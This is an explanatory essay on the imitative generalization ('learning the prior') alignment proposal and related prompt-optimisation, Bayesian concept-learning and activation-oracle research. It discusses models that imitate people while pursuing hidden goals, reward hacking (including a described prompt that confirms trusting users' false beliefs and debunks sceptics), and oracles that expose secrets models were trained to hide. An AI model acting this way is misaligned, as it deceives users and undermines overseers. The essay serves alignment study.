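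The procedure may also overcome the objection that human science is too slow, because an optimiser does the searching and people only judge the results. But Christiano lists several reasons why this could still be less efficient than ordinary training. Finding Z* may be much harder than fitting a network to D, learning to answer under many different Zs may be harder than learning to answer once, and doing both together may cause further problems. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these problems unless they proved impossible, but he did not present the proposal as a convincing case that the method is feasible.

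He also admits that people who have read a few pages may forecast less well than someone who spent years practising on D, let alone a network trained on all of it. Doing better would take a much larger Z, and amplification or debate to help people use it. Deciding what form Z should take is therefore a large part of the problem.

Barnes calls imitative generalization more a research proposal than an algorithm, and told AXRP in 2021 that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work. Some of its ingredients have since appeared in other work. A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) saw "big similarities" between imitative generalization and improving a model by searching for a better prompt. Both methods search over text that people can read.

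### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no books on the subject. They have a set of photographs, D, labelled with the correct breeds. Every husky in D happens to be on snow, but some huskies in the new set, D*, are on grass.

Z is a guidebook for labelling the photographs. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under another, people write "husky" whenever there are many white pixels in the bottom half of the picture. If huskies are the only breed in D photographed on snow, people using either guidebook label D equally well. Ordinary training doesn't particularly favor the wolf-like description over the white-pixel rule, so a network trained that way may well learn to detect snow.

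To see how the objective separates the guidebooks, suppose that D contains 200 photographs of huskies, and that people using either guidebook give the right label a probability of 0.9 on each. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so each guidebook scores −21.1 on the huskies. Suppose also that the guidebooks do equally well on all other breeds, so we can leave those out. Before seeing D, people give the first guidebook one chance in a thousand of being right and the second one chance in a million.

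| Guidebook | log Prior(Z) | Score on 200 huskies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf-like dog | −6.9 | −21.1 | −28.0 |
| White pixels below | −13.8 | −21.1 | −34.9 |

The guidebook that describes a husky as a wolf-like dog scores 6.9 nats higher, or a thousand to one, entirely because of the human prior. More photographs of huskies on snow would not change this lead as long as both guidebooks fit them equally well. People who use the higher-scoring guidebook to label D* call a husky on grass a husky, and a model trained on their labels learns to do the same.

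People can give the pixel rule a low prior without knowing anything about huskies, because they know that a breed's name normally refers to the animal and not to the ground beneath it. A network does not necessarily start with this general knowledge of how the world and human language work.

People can also be wrong about which rules are plausible, like those who blamed flu on bad air. The argument for the method is that people need some prior, since endless theories fit any set of data, and their own considered judgment, with whatever help they can get, is the best they have. If they concluded that a network's prior was better on some subject, they could adopt it there. This is a reasonable argument for choosing the human prior over one that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that the human prior is accurate.

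### How much a prior can overcome

The two guidebooks tied exactly, which rarely happens with real data. Suppose instead that the pixel rule does better by 0.001 nats per example, perhaps because a few photographs are so blurred that the snow is easier to see than the dog. This is about the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 0.900 and giving it 0.901. Over a thousand examples, the advantage adds up to one nat, which the human prior easily outweighs. Over a million, it adds up to 1,000 nats, and people could exclude the pixel rule only if they considered it e¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³⁴) times less plausible than the wolf-like dog.

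People have no intuition for odds like these, and a general preference for short explanations would not help, because the pixel rule is shorter than a description of a dog. So the method cannot depend on people giving bad rules a low enough prior to outweigh any advantage in the data. Under Bayes' rule, a large amount of evidence should overcome a prior, but here all of the evidence comes from photographs taken on snow.

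A better guidebook could solve the problem by explaining that huskies are wolf-like dogs and that the photographers in D happened to find theirs on snow, so the background is a useful clue only in that collection. People using this guidebook would get the extra 0.001 nats per example and would still recognise a husky on grass. The human prior would then only have to separate two guidebooks that fit equally well, as before. This works only if Z can express the better guidebook and the search finds it.

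The same issue arises with a much more dangerous candidate, which Barnes described on AXRP. A Z could instruct people to copy the output of a large neural network. If the network fits D very well, so do the people copying it. But then they are trusting the network on D*, which the method was supposed to avoid. Barnes wants the human prior to count against "just trust this black box", so that a Z that makes some of the network's knowledge explicit will score higher. Barnes thought this seemed "sort of doable" but very confusing. It is probably hard because, if the network predicts even slightly better than the best readable Z anyone has found, its advantage grows with every example, while the penalty for being a black box stays the same.

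### One best guess or a range

Choosing the Z with the highest total gives the single most probable hypothesis, called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. A full posterior instead gives every hypothesis a probability. Christiano wants Z to represent a full posterior, and Barnes told AXRP that the method is not meant to give a MAP estimate.

The difference matters when a decision depends on the less likely possibilities. Christiano's example of a claim in Z is that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects, is between 2 and 3, with every value equally likely. Suppose an epidemic begins with one case and spreads unchecked for ten rounds. The tenth round has about 1,000 new cases if R0 is 2, about 9,500 if it is 2.5, and about 59,000 if it is 3. The average over the whole range is about 15,900. A planner given only the middle value would underestimate the average outcome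 and have no warning of the worst one.

If Z is a spread of beliefs, "the probability that Z is true" no longer makes much sense, so something else has to take the place of the prior term. Christiano says that it is really the *KL divergence* between Z and the human prior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and q(h) the probability that Z gives it. The divergence is

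KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)],

which is zero when Z leaves the prior unchanged and grows as Z moves away from it. The search then maximises

Σ q(h) log P(D | h) − KL(q ‖ p).

This total equals log P(D) minus the divergence between q and the true posterior, so it is greatest when q is the posterior. Barnes therefore says that with this change the method gives the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

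However, this is true only if the score averages the logarithms for each hypothesis separately. Christiano expects a person's answer to reflect the uncertainty in Z, so the person averages the probabilities before the score takes the logarithm, which can give a very different result. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely at first, and that 60 out of 100 tosses are heads. If people forecast each toss in isolation, the Z with the best score assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the 80% hypothesis, because that produces a forecast of 60% heads. But the same coin produced all 100 tosses, and together they favour the 80% hypothesis by about a trillion to one. Letting people consider one example at a time therefore saves them much work but requires extra care when Z contains uncertainty.

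*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Christiano's text as somewhat ambiguous, because he also describes the best Z as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on past data, which sounds like a single best guess. It uses the MAP version, on the grounds that nobody has described another concretely enough to work with. This seems sensible for studying the method for now, though a real system would have to report its uncertainty.

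### Why the networks never have to leap

The safety argument depends on using each network only on cases like the ones it trained on. The training cases and the later ones must be independent and identically distributed (IID), which here means that they come at random from the same pool.

The model of people's priors learns from Zs the search is considering and then scores more Zs of that kind. The model of people's answers on D learns from examples in D under the current Z. The last model learns from people's answers to a random part of D* and then answers the rest of D*. It is people who generalize from snow to grass, and from past to future, by applying Z* to the new cases.

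This lets developers measure how often the last model disagrees with people. They can hold back 1,000 of the human answers from training and compare the model's answers with them. If it disagrees on 20, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of disagreement on the remaining questions is between roughly 1% and 3%. A test on photographs from D would not give such a precise estimate for huskies on grass. People can also keep checking random answers once the system is in use, since anyone with Z* can work out what the answer should be.

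The test measures agreement with people who use Z*. If Z* is wrong, or if people misapply it, the model will learn their mistakes and still pass.

The argument is more complicated when people need AI assistants to use a large Z. A commenter, jon_crescent, asked Christiano whether this would bring back the original problem, because an assistant trained on D might behave unpredictably when helping with D*. Christiano replied that developers could train the assistants on both sets together or train separate ones for each, and that nobody should train them on D and then run them on D*. This keeps the assistants on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but developers must then supervise their help on D*, where mistakes are harder to notice.

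### Does the problem come back at one remove?

The last model, which predicts the human forecasts, is still a neural network, with the same strange bias towards small weights or whatever else training favours. A commenter called ESRogs asked whether the method had only moved the problem, since the network's prior now determines how it predicts those forecasts. Would it help to add another layer by training a model to predict what a person would predict that a person would predict?

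Christiano answered that developers can collect as many random samples from D* as they want, and that networks work well in those conditions. A strange prior matters most where the data don't determine the answer. For example, if no training photograph shows a husky on grass, the network's label for one depends on the prior, but if thousands do, and people who have the guidebook labeled them, it depends on the data.

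This doesn't entirely remove the network's prior. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some inputs after training on the same human answers, and the labels can't be the cause. Christiano accepts that he was talking about generalising from one pool of cases to another. When someone asked whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to fool a network, he said it would. The reply to ESRogs holds for typical cases, since another layer of prediction would add nothing, but it doesn't cover cases chosen to cause trouble.

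### Failures too rare to see

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, objected that even random samples can miss something terrible. Suppose people supply N answers for training and the system then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. A model could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N). If N is 10,000, that is one answer in 100,000 on average. The chance of at least one catastrophic answer is only about 10% over the 10,000 training questions, but 63% over the 100,000 that follow. This policy doesn't require the model to detect whether it is still in training.

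A practical amount of testing cannot rule this out. If 10,000 random checks find no catastrophic answers, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 30 catastrophes in 100,000 answers. Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, agreed with Kokotajlo that random samples guarantee the right behaviour only in the limit of infinite data, and that with limited data a deceptive model could still misbehave some of the time.

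Christiano conceded that the method addresses only the average quality of the answers, and that something else must deal with failures too rare to appear in training. One candidate is *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on those. But he argued that without imitative generalization "you weren't even in the game", because nobody could tell whether a given answer was good or bad. Developers could find a dangerous plan and still approve it. If people with Z* can recognise bad answers, searching for more like them becomes worthwhile.

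Christiano also admitted that in the real world the questions will change somewhat between training and use. He regards this as the ordinary problem of making a network robust, and he aimed to leave developers with only that problem. How much this achieves depends on how much harm a single failure does, since mislabelling three dogs in 10,000 hardly matters but approving one theft may lose the diamond for good.

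### A model that imitates people for its own reasons

The bad answers in Kokotajlo's example could arise by chance. Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, raised the possibility that a model could give such answers because it is pursuing a goal. Training rewards the model for generalising as people do, but the model might acquire the goal of gaining power and give human-like answers only while they serve that goal. Researchers call this a failure of *inner alignment*, which means that the goal a model has acquired differs from the goal that training rewards. Such a model would answer perfectly both during training and on the held-back test.

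Imitative generalization does not directly solve this problem. It changes what people ask the networks to learn and makes the desired answers available, but a network with a hidden goal could learn to give those answers too. The concern applies to the models that guide the search for Z as well as to the one that gives the final answers. A commenter, Chantiel, asked how anyone could get a safe prior from one that might be unsafe, since whatever was manipulating the first could try to shape the second. People could inspect the learned prior for signs of manipulation, but the manipulator would have an incentive to make it look harmless. Christiano did not reply to Chantiel's comment.

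Having to persuade people puts some limits on a manipulator. Its preferred claims would have to appear in Z, where people judge their plausibility, and would have to help people predict D. That is harder than hiding something in a network's weights, at least while Z is short enough to read carefully.

Shah thought it possible that whatever solves inner alignment will also solve the problem of unsafe priors as a side effect. Developers might then not need a human-like prior, and could avoid the extra work of searching for Z. This is a serious challenge to the method, because it was first meant to stop the network's prior from producing models with hidden goals. But the method still has a purpose if the solution involves finding bad answers and training the model not to give them, since somebody would have to know that the answers were bad.

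## Writing the background knowledge in words

The objective can score a Z in any form, but ordinary text is the obvious choice because people can read it, judge how plausible its claims are, apply them to a new case and cross out a sentence they distrust. They can't do any of this with a network's weights. Someone who suspects that a network has learned a rule about snow would have to find the rule in the weights before they could remove it. Christiano doesn't think that using text restricts Z very much, because he believes text is "in some sense" universal if amplification or debate works at all.

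Barnes is more worried in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, and thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length. A useful Z might also be too long for anyone to read in full, and searching over long texts is hard.

### Searching without a gradient

A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training algorithm can calculate a *gradient*, which shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Calculating the gradient for all the weights at once takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

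Text doesn't change smoothly. A guidebook's description of a husky can be changed from "looks like a wolf" to "looks like a fox", with no step halfway between. If Z has 1,000 words and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 50 million ways to replace a single word. The search has to score the new text on the data to find out whether a replacement helps. Many useful revisions also change several sentences together.

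Christiano suggests letting people guide the search. They would write candidate Zs or propose changes to the current one, and developers would train a model to imitate this process. Such a model can turn a short list of numbers into a text. Unlike words, the numbers can change smoothly, so the search could adjust them instead, and the model f could use them too. For this to help, the model of human exploration has to be fairly easy to learn, and searching over its numbers has to be easier than the corresponding search over networks. Christiano thinks both are quite plausible.

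Language models can now propose the revisions themselves, but the results depend heavily on luck. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, studied a method in which one language model makes predictions by following a written hypothesis and another rewrites the hypothesis after seeing the errors. In 15 attempts to learn the same kind of straight-line relationship, the average squared error on new points ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. When the hidden rule was that a list of four whole numbers contains a zero, some attempts reached 100% accuracy and one only 32%. The method accepts every rewrite, so one bad rewrite can replace a good hypothesis.

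Zhang and colleagues instead keep ten hypotheses and accept a rewrite with probability

min(1, P(batch | new hypothesis) / P(batch | old hypothesis)),

where the batch is a handful of training examples. In the classification tasks, a correct answer counts as 0.95 and a wrong one as 0.05. A rewrite that gets one more example wrong therefore has about a 5% chance of replacing the old version. On a task where the rule was that the digits add up to an even number, this check raised accuracy from 75.0% to 97.2%. A second version, which also copies strong hypotheses and drops weak ones, reached 100% in all three repetitions. Both versions took about 15 times as long as a single ordinary attempt.

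Ten readable hypotheses with weights come close to the range of beliefs that Christiano wants Z to express. But the tasks were small and artificial, with 100 training examples each. The formula also has no prior. The starting hypotheses reflect what a language model tends to write, but the method doesn't score how plausible they are. If a language model proposed replacing the description of a husky as wolf-like with the white-pixel rule, and both labelled the photographs equally well, the method would always accept the change.

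### Knowledge that resists description

Even a perfect search can't find a good text if none exists. Barnes thinks it is probably much harder to explain in words how to recognise dog breeds than to show someone examples. People recognise animals quickly and unconsciously, and a labeller who works through a written list of features may do worse than one who simply looks. Pictures could help, such as a diagram of each breed's key characteristics.

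The diagram works because people are very good at seeing. They have no comparable skill for understanding how proteins fold, so it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about it. Even for images, Barnes expects that a written account of everything a vision model knows would be extremely long.

### A text too long to read

Christiano accepts that a text expressing complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude larger than the model that uses it. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words.

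He proposes having a second model, M_z, represent the text implicitly, without ever writing it out. When asked for word number i, M_z outputs that word, and Z is the text that would result from asking for every word. Developers then only have to store M_z, and people only have to look at the parts they ask for.

Christiano doubts that this would work for one long string of words, because M_z might have to supply word number 400 billion without having written the sentence it belongs to. He is more hopeful about a tree whose top is an object too complicated to describe briefly. M_z can break that object down into slightly simpler ones, and break those down in turn, until it reaches pieces a person can read directly. It only has to perform one step at a time.

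Christiano had earlier sketched how to build such a hierarchy. It starts with snippets of English that a person can understand in five seconds. A description can combine up to 1,000 snippets, and an *encoder* compresses the description into one symbol of a richer language. A *decoder* expands the symbol when somebody needs the details. Up to 1,000 of these symbols can then form a larger description, which a second encoder compresses, and so on. One symbol can stand for a million snippets after two rounds and a trillion after four. A person who wants to check one detail expands only the symbols that lead to it.

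To train the first encoder, a person compares descriptions before and after the round trip and judges how good the reconstruction is. At higher levels, where the person can't read the symbols, assistants trained on the level below help with the comparison. No encoder can preserve everything, so it learns to drop what its overseers don't expect to need, which is a problem for ELK. The transistor effect in the SmartVault story matters because nobody expects it to, and an encoder might discard it unless the assistants recognized its importance. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the scheme was realistic.

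Searching for the best M_z is difficult because the model f has to take the background knowledge as an input, and feeding it an entire network for every question would take too much computation. Christiano would therefore give M_z a second input, a short list of numbers z, and each setting of z would select a different library. Developers would use iterated amplification to train M_z to imitate how people with AI help would explore possible libraries. The search would then maximise the same objective as before, with z in place of Z.

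The winning z is only a list of numbers. Its readable version exists as the answers that M_z gives when someone asks about it.

Text this long loses some of what made text attractive. People can read a whole page and know that they have missed nothing, but they can read only a tiny sample of a trillion words and have to rely on someone to pick the passages that matter. Christiano would use amplification or debate for that.

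### Learning in the system prompt

Experiments with shorter texts can at least show what happens when a system has to put everything it learns into words. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll applied this idea to *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a flaw in how its developers calculate its reward. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, can teach a model to do this, but the trick is then somewhere in the weights. People can look for it in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but a model doesn't have to write down a decision it can make in a single step.

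The researchers used a program called GEPA to improve the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before each task, without changing the model's weights. One language model, the executor, attempts the training tasks under the current prompt, and a reward function scores its answers. A second model, the optimiser, receives the tasks, answers and scores, and revises the prompt to improve it. GEPA repeats these steps and keeps the prompts that score highest.

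They tried it in three settings, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

- The executor answers multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer. It earns reward for following the hint where there is one and for answering correctly elsewhere.
- Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The executor earns reward for agreeing with the trusting users.
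- The executor builds a chain of words, such as "rock", "roll", "dice", in which each pair belongs to a familiar phrase, and then criticises its own work. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a mistake can lower the reward.

In all three settings, a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. Models that hacked about as often after reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their reasoning. One prompt from the second setting told the executor to search the notes for signs of scepticism, such as consulting doctors or checking facts, and for signs of blind trust, then to debunk the sceptics' ideas and confirm the believers'. Models trained with reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and very rarely mentioned choosing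 their answer based on how trusting the user was.

The comparison favours the prompts somewhat, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. Hacks in programming tasks usually take some planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning. But in any setting, prompts have the advantage that people can read them in full before using them. A model's reasoning covers one case at a time, so a strategy for rare cases doesn't appear in it until such a case comes up.

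People can also edit the prompt. The researchers had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking. The flawed reward generally went down, the executor hacked less, and it did better on the measure the researchers actually cared about. In the example with the trusting users, the remaining instructions told the executor to point out the lack of scientific evidence and recommend steps such as therapy. Each run produces only one prompt, so a person could reasonably edit it by hand.

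GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many tiny ones, so it may miss strategies that reinforcement learning finds. The researchers therefore trained a *teacher* with reinforcement learning on the same task and gave GEPA the teacher's responses. This partly closed the performance gap, even without the teacher's reasoning. It is a small example of putting into words what a network has already learned. But GEPA learns only from what the teacher does, so two teachers that behave identically in training for different reasons, such as a direct translator and a human simulator, would lead to the same prompt.

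In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The researchers suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in language, much as Barnes feared, but they also see many ways to improve the search. The search can also make a prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for a set of school mathematics problems, and its revisions lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%.

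### Where the resemblance ends

The parts of the experiment correspond roughly to those of imitative generalization:

| Imitative generalization | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|
| Z, the background knowledge | The system prompt |
| D, questions with known answers | The training tasks |
| f, which imitates a person who takes Z to be true | The executor, a language model that follows the prompt |
| How probable f makes the known answers | The reward |
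| The human prior on Z | No equivalent during the search |

The executor is a poor match for f because it does not imitate a person, and it has habits and knowledge of its own that the prompt never has to mention. In an early version of the word-chain task, the instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, but the executor often offered no criticism, even before any optimisation. Because it was already hacking, the search gained nothing by adding an instruction to hack. To study how the habit was learned, the researchers had to rewrite the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

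Deleting the bad instructions sometimes left text that looked harmless but still encouraged hacking. One prompt still described the executor as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script. When the hint in an exam question was a fake grading script, this description made the executor copy the script's answer more often. Another prompt recommended jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the executor confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. Hacking was less common than under the full prompt but did not disappear.

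A person who read that they were a logic engine would probably not conclude that they should copy a wrong answer. A model that accurately imitated this person would not either, so including the phrase would not help a candidate Z in the search. Both the unstated habits and the remnants therefore come from using an ordinary language model where imitative generalization calls for a model of a person. They show what could go wrong if f imitated people badly.

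GEPA's prompts were readable mainly because a language model wrote them; the reward did not require readability. Some other methods use a gradient to search for prompts, and they can produce random-looking strings that still control a model's behaviour. The researchers never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they do not expect one unless somebody trains the optimiser to write that way.

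A human prior would have influenced the search itself somewhat, whereas deletion comes after it. By then GEPA has optimized a prompt that could rely on the shortcut, and it may never have searched for good instructions for the cases the shortcut covered. Deletion also involves a different judgment. "The reward goes to whoever follows the hint" is true of the training tasks, and a person might find it plausible. They would delete it because nobody wants the model to act on it.

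### Fitting a prior to people's judgments

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) put a human prior into a search over text. One test was the *number game*, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set between 1 and 100 and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. If the only example is 16, the set could be the square numbers, the powers of two, the even numbers, or just 16 and 97.

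In Ellis's model, a language model looks at the examples and proposes up to 100 possible sets in plain English. The same model then translates each description into a short program, so that a computer can list the members. If a set C has |C| members, each member has a probability of about 1/|C| of appearing as an example. There are seven powers of two between 1 and 100 and 50 even numbers. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 therefore have a likelihood of (1/7)⁴ under the powers of two and (1/50)⁴ under the even numbers, a ratio of about 2,600 to one. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares people with language models on this game, and its Bayesian model includes the same preference for small sets under the name *size principle*.

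Likelihood alone leads to silly answers, though. After the single example 16, the set "97 and 16" has a likelihood of 1/2, while the powers of two have a likelihood of only 1/7. People never take "97 and 16" seriously, and the prior has to account for that.

Ellis did not ask anyone how plausible the descriptions sounded. A small language model turned each description into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), and the prior was

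p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C)),

where θ is a list of 384 adjustable weights. Ellis fitted θ to people's answers about the numbers. If people's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is r and the model's probability is p, the fit maximises the sum of

r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p),

which is greatest when p equals r. Barnes would have people compare Zs directly, which could be very hard for a whole body of knowledge. Ellis's way needs only the ordinary judgments that people make when they apply an idea, but it reproduces their mistakes along with their good sense.

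With 50 to 100 proposals, the fitted prior closely matched ratings that Ellis had held back from the fitting, though these were averages over just eight people. A larger test used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 logical rules about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object". The model accounted for 81% of the variation in their answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. Fitting the prior made a big difference. Without it, the model scored each description by the probability a language model gave its wording, and two phrasings of the same rule could get very different scores.

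Ellis also tested the fitted prior on two rules that were not in the data. The model predicted that people would learn to pick out the shapes with the most common colour after two batches of examples, and they did. For the least common colour, it predicted four batches, and people needed three. The prior carried over to rules it had not been fitted on, though only 16 people took part and the new rules resembled the old ones.

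In one of the mistakes that the model reproduced, the correct rule was to pick the largest object if it was also blue, but both the people and the model apparently learned to pick the largest of the blue objects. When Ellis fitted the prior for accuracy instead of resemblance to people, the model could do slightly better than people, but it predicted their answers less well. The most human prior was therefore not the most accurate one. The loss in accuracy was small, but the tasks involved only coloured shapes, which people understand completely.

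Ellis used GPT-4 on its own as a comparison in the number game, and its ratings were very different from people's. Newer models may behave differently, but developers who want a language model to stand in for a person would have to check.

### Other ways to set the prior

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) also fits a prior for the number game to human data, with a separate adjustable value for each of 5,084 fixed hypotheses. This prior can match people's preferences in detail, but it can't score a hypothesis outside the list, whereas Ellis's prior can score any sentence. A second version also adjusts how strongly each hypothesis predicts each number, which adds more than half a million values. After this fitting, the hypothesis "even numbers" may no longer mean exactly the even numbers. That may not matter for predicting behaviour, but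 if Z had such entries, their wording would no longer be a reliable guide to their meaning.

Ellis and others have since tried doing without a fitted prior. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) pairs each description with a program and treats shorter descriptions as more plausible. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, its model predicted which ones people would find hard. Limited to five proposals, it predicted this far better than an earlier system that searched through 500,000 programs.

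So brevity is a good enough stand-in for how plausible humans find a description in puzzles of this kind, but it would not be for the huskies. In this version of the number game, each extra word makes a description about 2.7 times less plausible. "A large fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" has nine words and "white pixels in the bottom half" has six, so the same formula would make the pixel description about 20 times more plausible.

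Piriyakulkij and colleagues also reproduced one way people depart from Bayes' rule. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on the rule "numbers around 30", and they keep it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the 31. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order. The model shows the same effect as people because it keeps only a limited pool of hypotheses and revises them as the examples arrive. In another game, where players discover a rule by building arrangements of shapes, giving the model more computation eventually made it *less* like people. Imitative generalization would avoid the dependence on order, since people judge each example separately and a computer adds up the scores.

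All of these systems work with ideas that fit into a sentence or a short program. Ellis left out concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog". Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that their method cannot learn what the underlying language model does not already understand, and that it is unlikely to describe fast inferences that people can't put into words. A language model trained on human writing would have no description of a transistor effect that no human has understood. People who can recognize a husky at a glance often could not write down how they do it.

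## Using a labelled neural network as the background knowledge

A neural network can store this kind of wordless knowledge in its weights. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes therefore suggests that Z could also be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might read "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", and another might identify the final neuron as the one for huskies.

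The search adjusts the weights and notes together, and the score has the same two terms as before. To label a photograph, people assume the notes are true, run the network and read the final neuron.

The other notes let people answer further questions about the picture. For ELK, this matters more than the labelling. In the vault example, the only known answers are camera footage, so people would need to find a part of the network that tracks the diamond, with a note that correctly identifies it.

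### A labeller who cannot see

Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. A written guidebook would have to take this person through each picture pixel by pixel, with calculations to find the edges and then the shapes. Looking for edges in one direction in a 200-by-200 photograph, with a filter that compares nine neighbouring pixels, takes 360,000 multiplications, and the labeller would still have to find shapes such as ears. With a labelled network, the labeller only has to read off whether the parts for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats are active. The written part of Z can be much shorter because it doesn't have to explain how the network finds an edge.

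Sighted people are in a similar position when the subject is protein folding or the physics of a memory chip. Barnes also expects this kind of Z to be easier to search for than a very long text. Developers can first train the network on D in the ordinary way, so it already contains useful features of dogs before anyone writes a note.

But this loses some of the method's benefit, because any part of the network that people leave as a black box still generalises the way networks do. With a written guidebook, people apply what was learned from the snow photographs to the grass ones. Here the network also runs on the new photographs, and its ear detector has only been trained on D. If the detector works by finding dark triangles against a white background, it will fail on grass, and the blind labeller will not notice.

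### Catching a false label

Suppose part of the network detects snow, but the search labels it "husky detector". Every husky in D is on snow, so people who trust the label give the right answers throughout D. Since the data provide no evidence against the label, the human prior has to assign it a low probability.

Barnes hopes that people will spot the mistake from the connections between the parts. Suppose the final neuron, labelled "husky", adds 0.1 for ears, 0.1 for a fluffy coat and 5 for snow. Someone who sees that it fires almost entirely because of snow can reject the labels as implausible, since a dog's breed doesn't depend on its surroundings.

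This works only if the label on the snow part is right. If the search had called that part "pale fluffy coat", its connection to the husky neuron would look sensible. To catch the mistake, a person would have to look at the lower-level connections and ask why a coat detector responds to smooth white areas at the bottom of the picture. But the blind labeller wanted to leave these details in a black box, which shortens Z but also hides the connections that would expose the false label.

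More generally, Barnes acknowledges that it isn't clear what weights and notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to use all of its knowledge or judge how plausible it is.

### Why Z may end up as the weights

Christiano originally imagined Z as a text much larger than any network, with a second model supplying passages on request. About a year later, he had largely moved away from this idea. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes him as expecting that Z must "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network".

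Christiano's reason was competitiveness. Ordinary training already compresses billions of examples into a network's weights, and an honest system only has to compete with that network. Z can therefore be about the same size as the network. But if Z has to predict as well with similar compute, it will probably have to look a lot like the network too. Christiano thought this seemed really hard and might just be the original problem in another form.

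Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, reached a similar view. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes him as writing in April 2022 that using the weights as Z is "a likely endpoint". It also uses his phrase "homomorphic image", which here means a copy of the weights that preserves their structure.

A large network's weights would also take far too long to read. Christiano initially set this problem aside by assuming that people had plenty of time to study Z. He expected that if the method worked for them, it would be straightforward to extend it to people with limited time.

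### Microscope AI

If Z is close to the weights of an ordinary network, the plan starts to resemble *Microscope AI*, proposed by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. As Barnes describes it, developers train a network, examine what it has learned, and use that knowledge to help people do the task. They never use the network directly, so they don't have to deploy anything like an agent. They can also find concepts that generalise badly before anyone relies on them.

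Both plans need a form of the network's knowledge that people can understand. Microscope AI extracts it after training, while imitative generalization searches for it directly. Barnes gives the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations for every significant neuron and layer in several vision networks, as an example of what this form might look like. The team that built it learned a lot from playing with it about telling dog breeds apart, but Barnes thought it was hard to say whether such tools could give people everything a network knows.

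*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalization would collapse into Microscope AI if Irving is right. It might come close, especially if the search starts from a network that developers have already trained on D. But Microscope AI has to interpret whatever network training produces, whereas a joint search can still change the network. If people think it implausible that a neuron for huskies would depend on snow, the search can move towards weights that use ears and coats instead, but only if something can write accurate labels.

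### Asking one model about another

Language models can now write such labels, though mostly for networks that have finished training, as in Microscope AI. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) comes closest to Barnes's notes on individual parts. It trains a language model to explain a feature, which is a direction in a network's activations that another program has picked out. The language model receives only the direction, without examples of text that activate it.

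An *activation oracle* answers questions about a larger piece of a model's internal state. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run a target model on a prompt and copy some of its activations into the prompt of a second language model, the oracle. They ask the oracle an ordinary question, such as what word the target is hiding, and it answers in words. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the target's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the activations.

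The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one game, the target model gives hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When the target was following hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that involves only talking to the target.

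Another test asked the oracles for facts the target had learned in training about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

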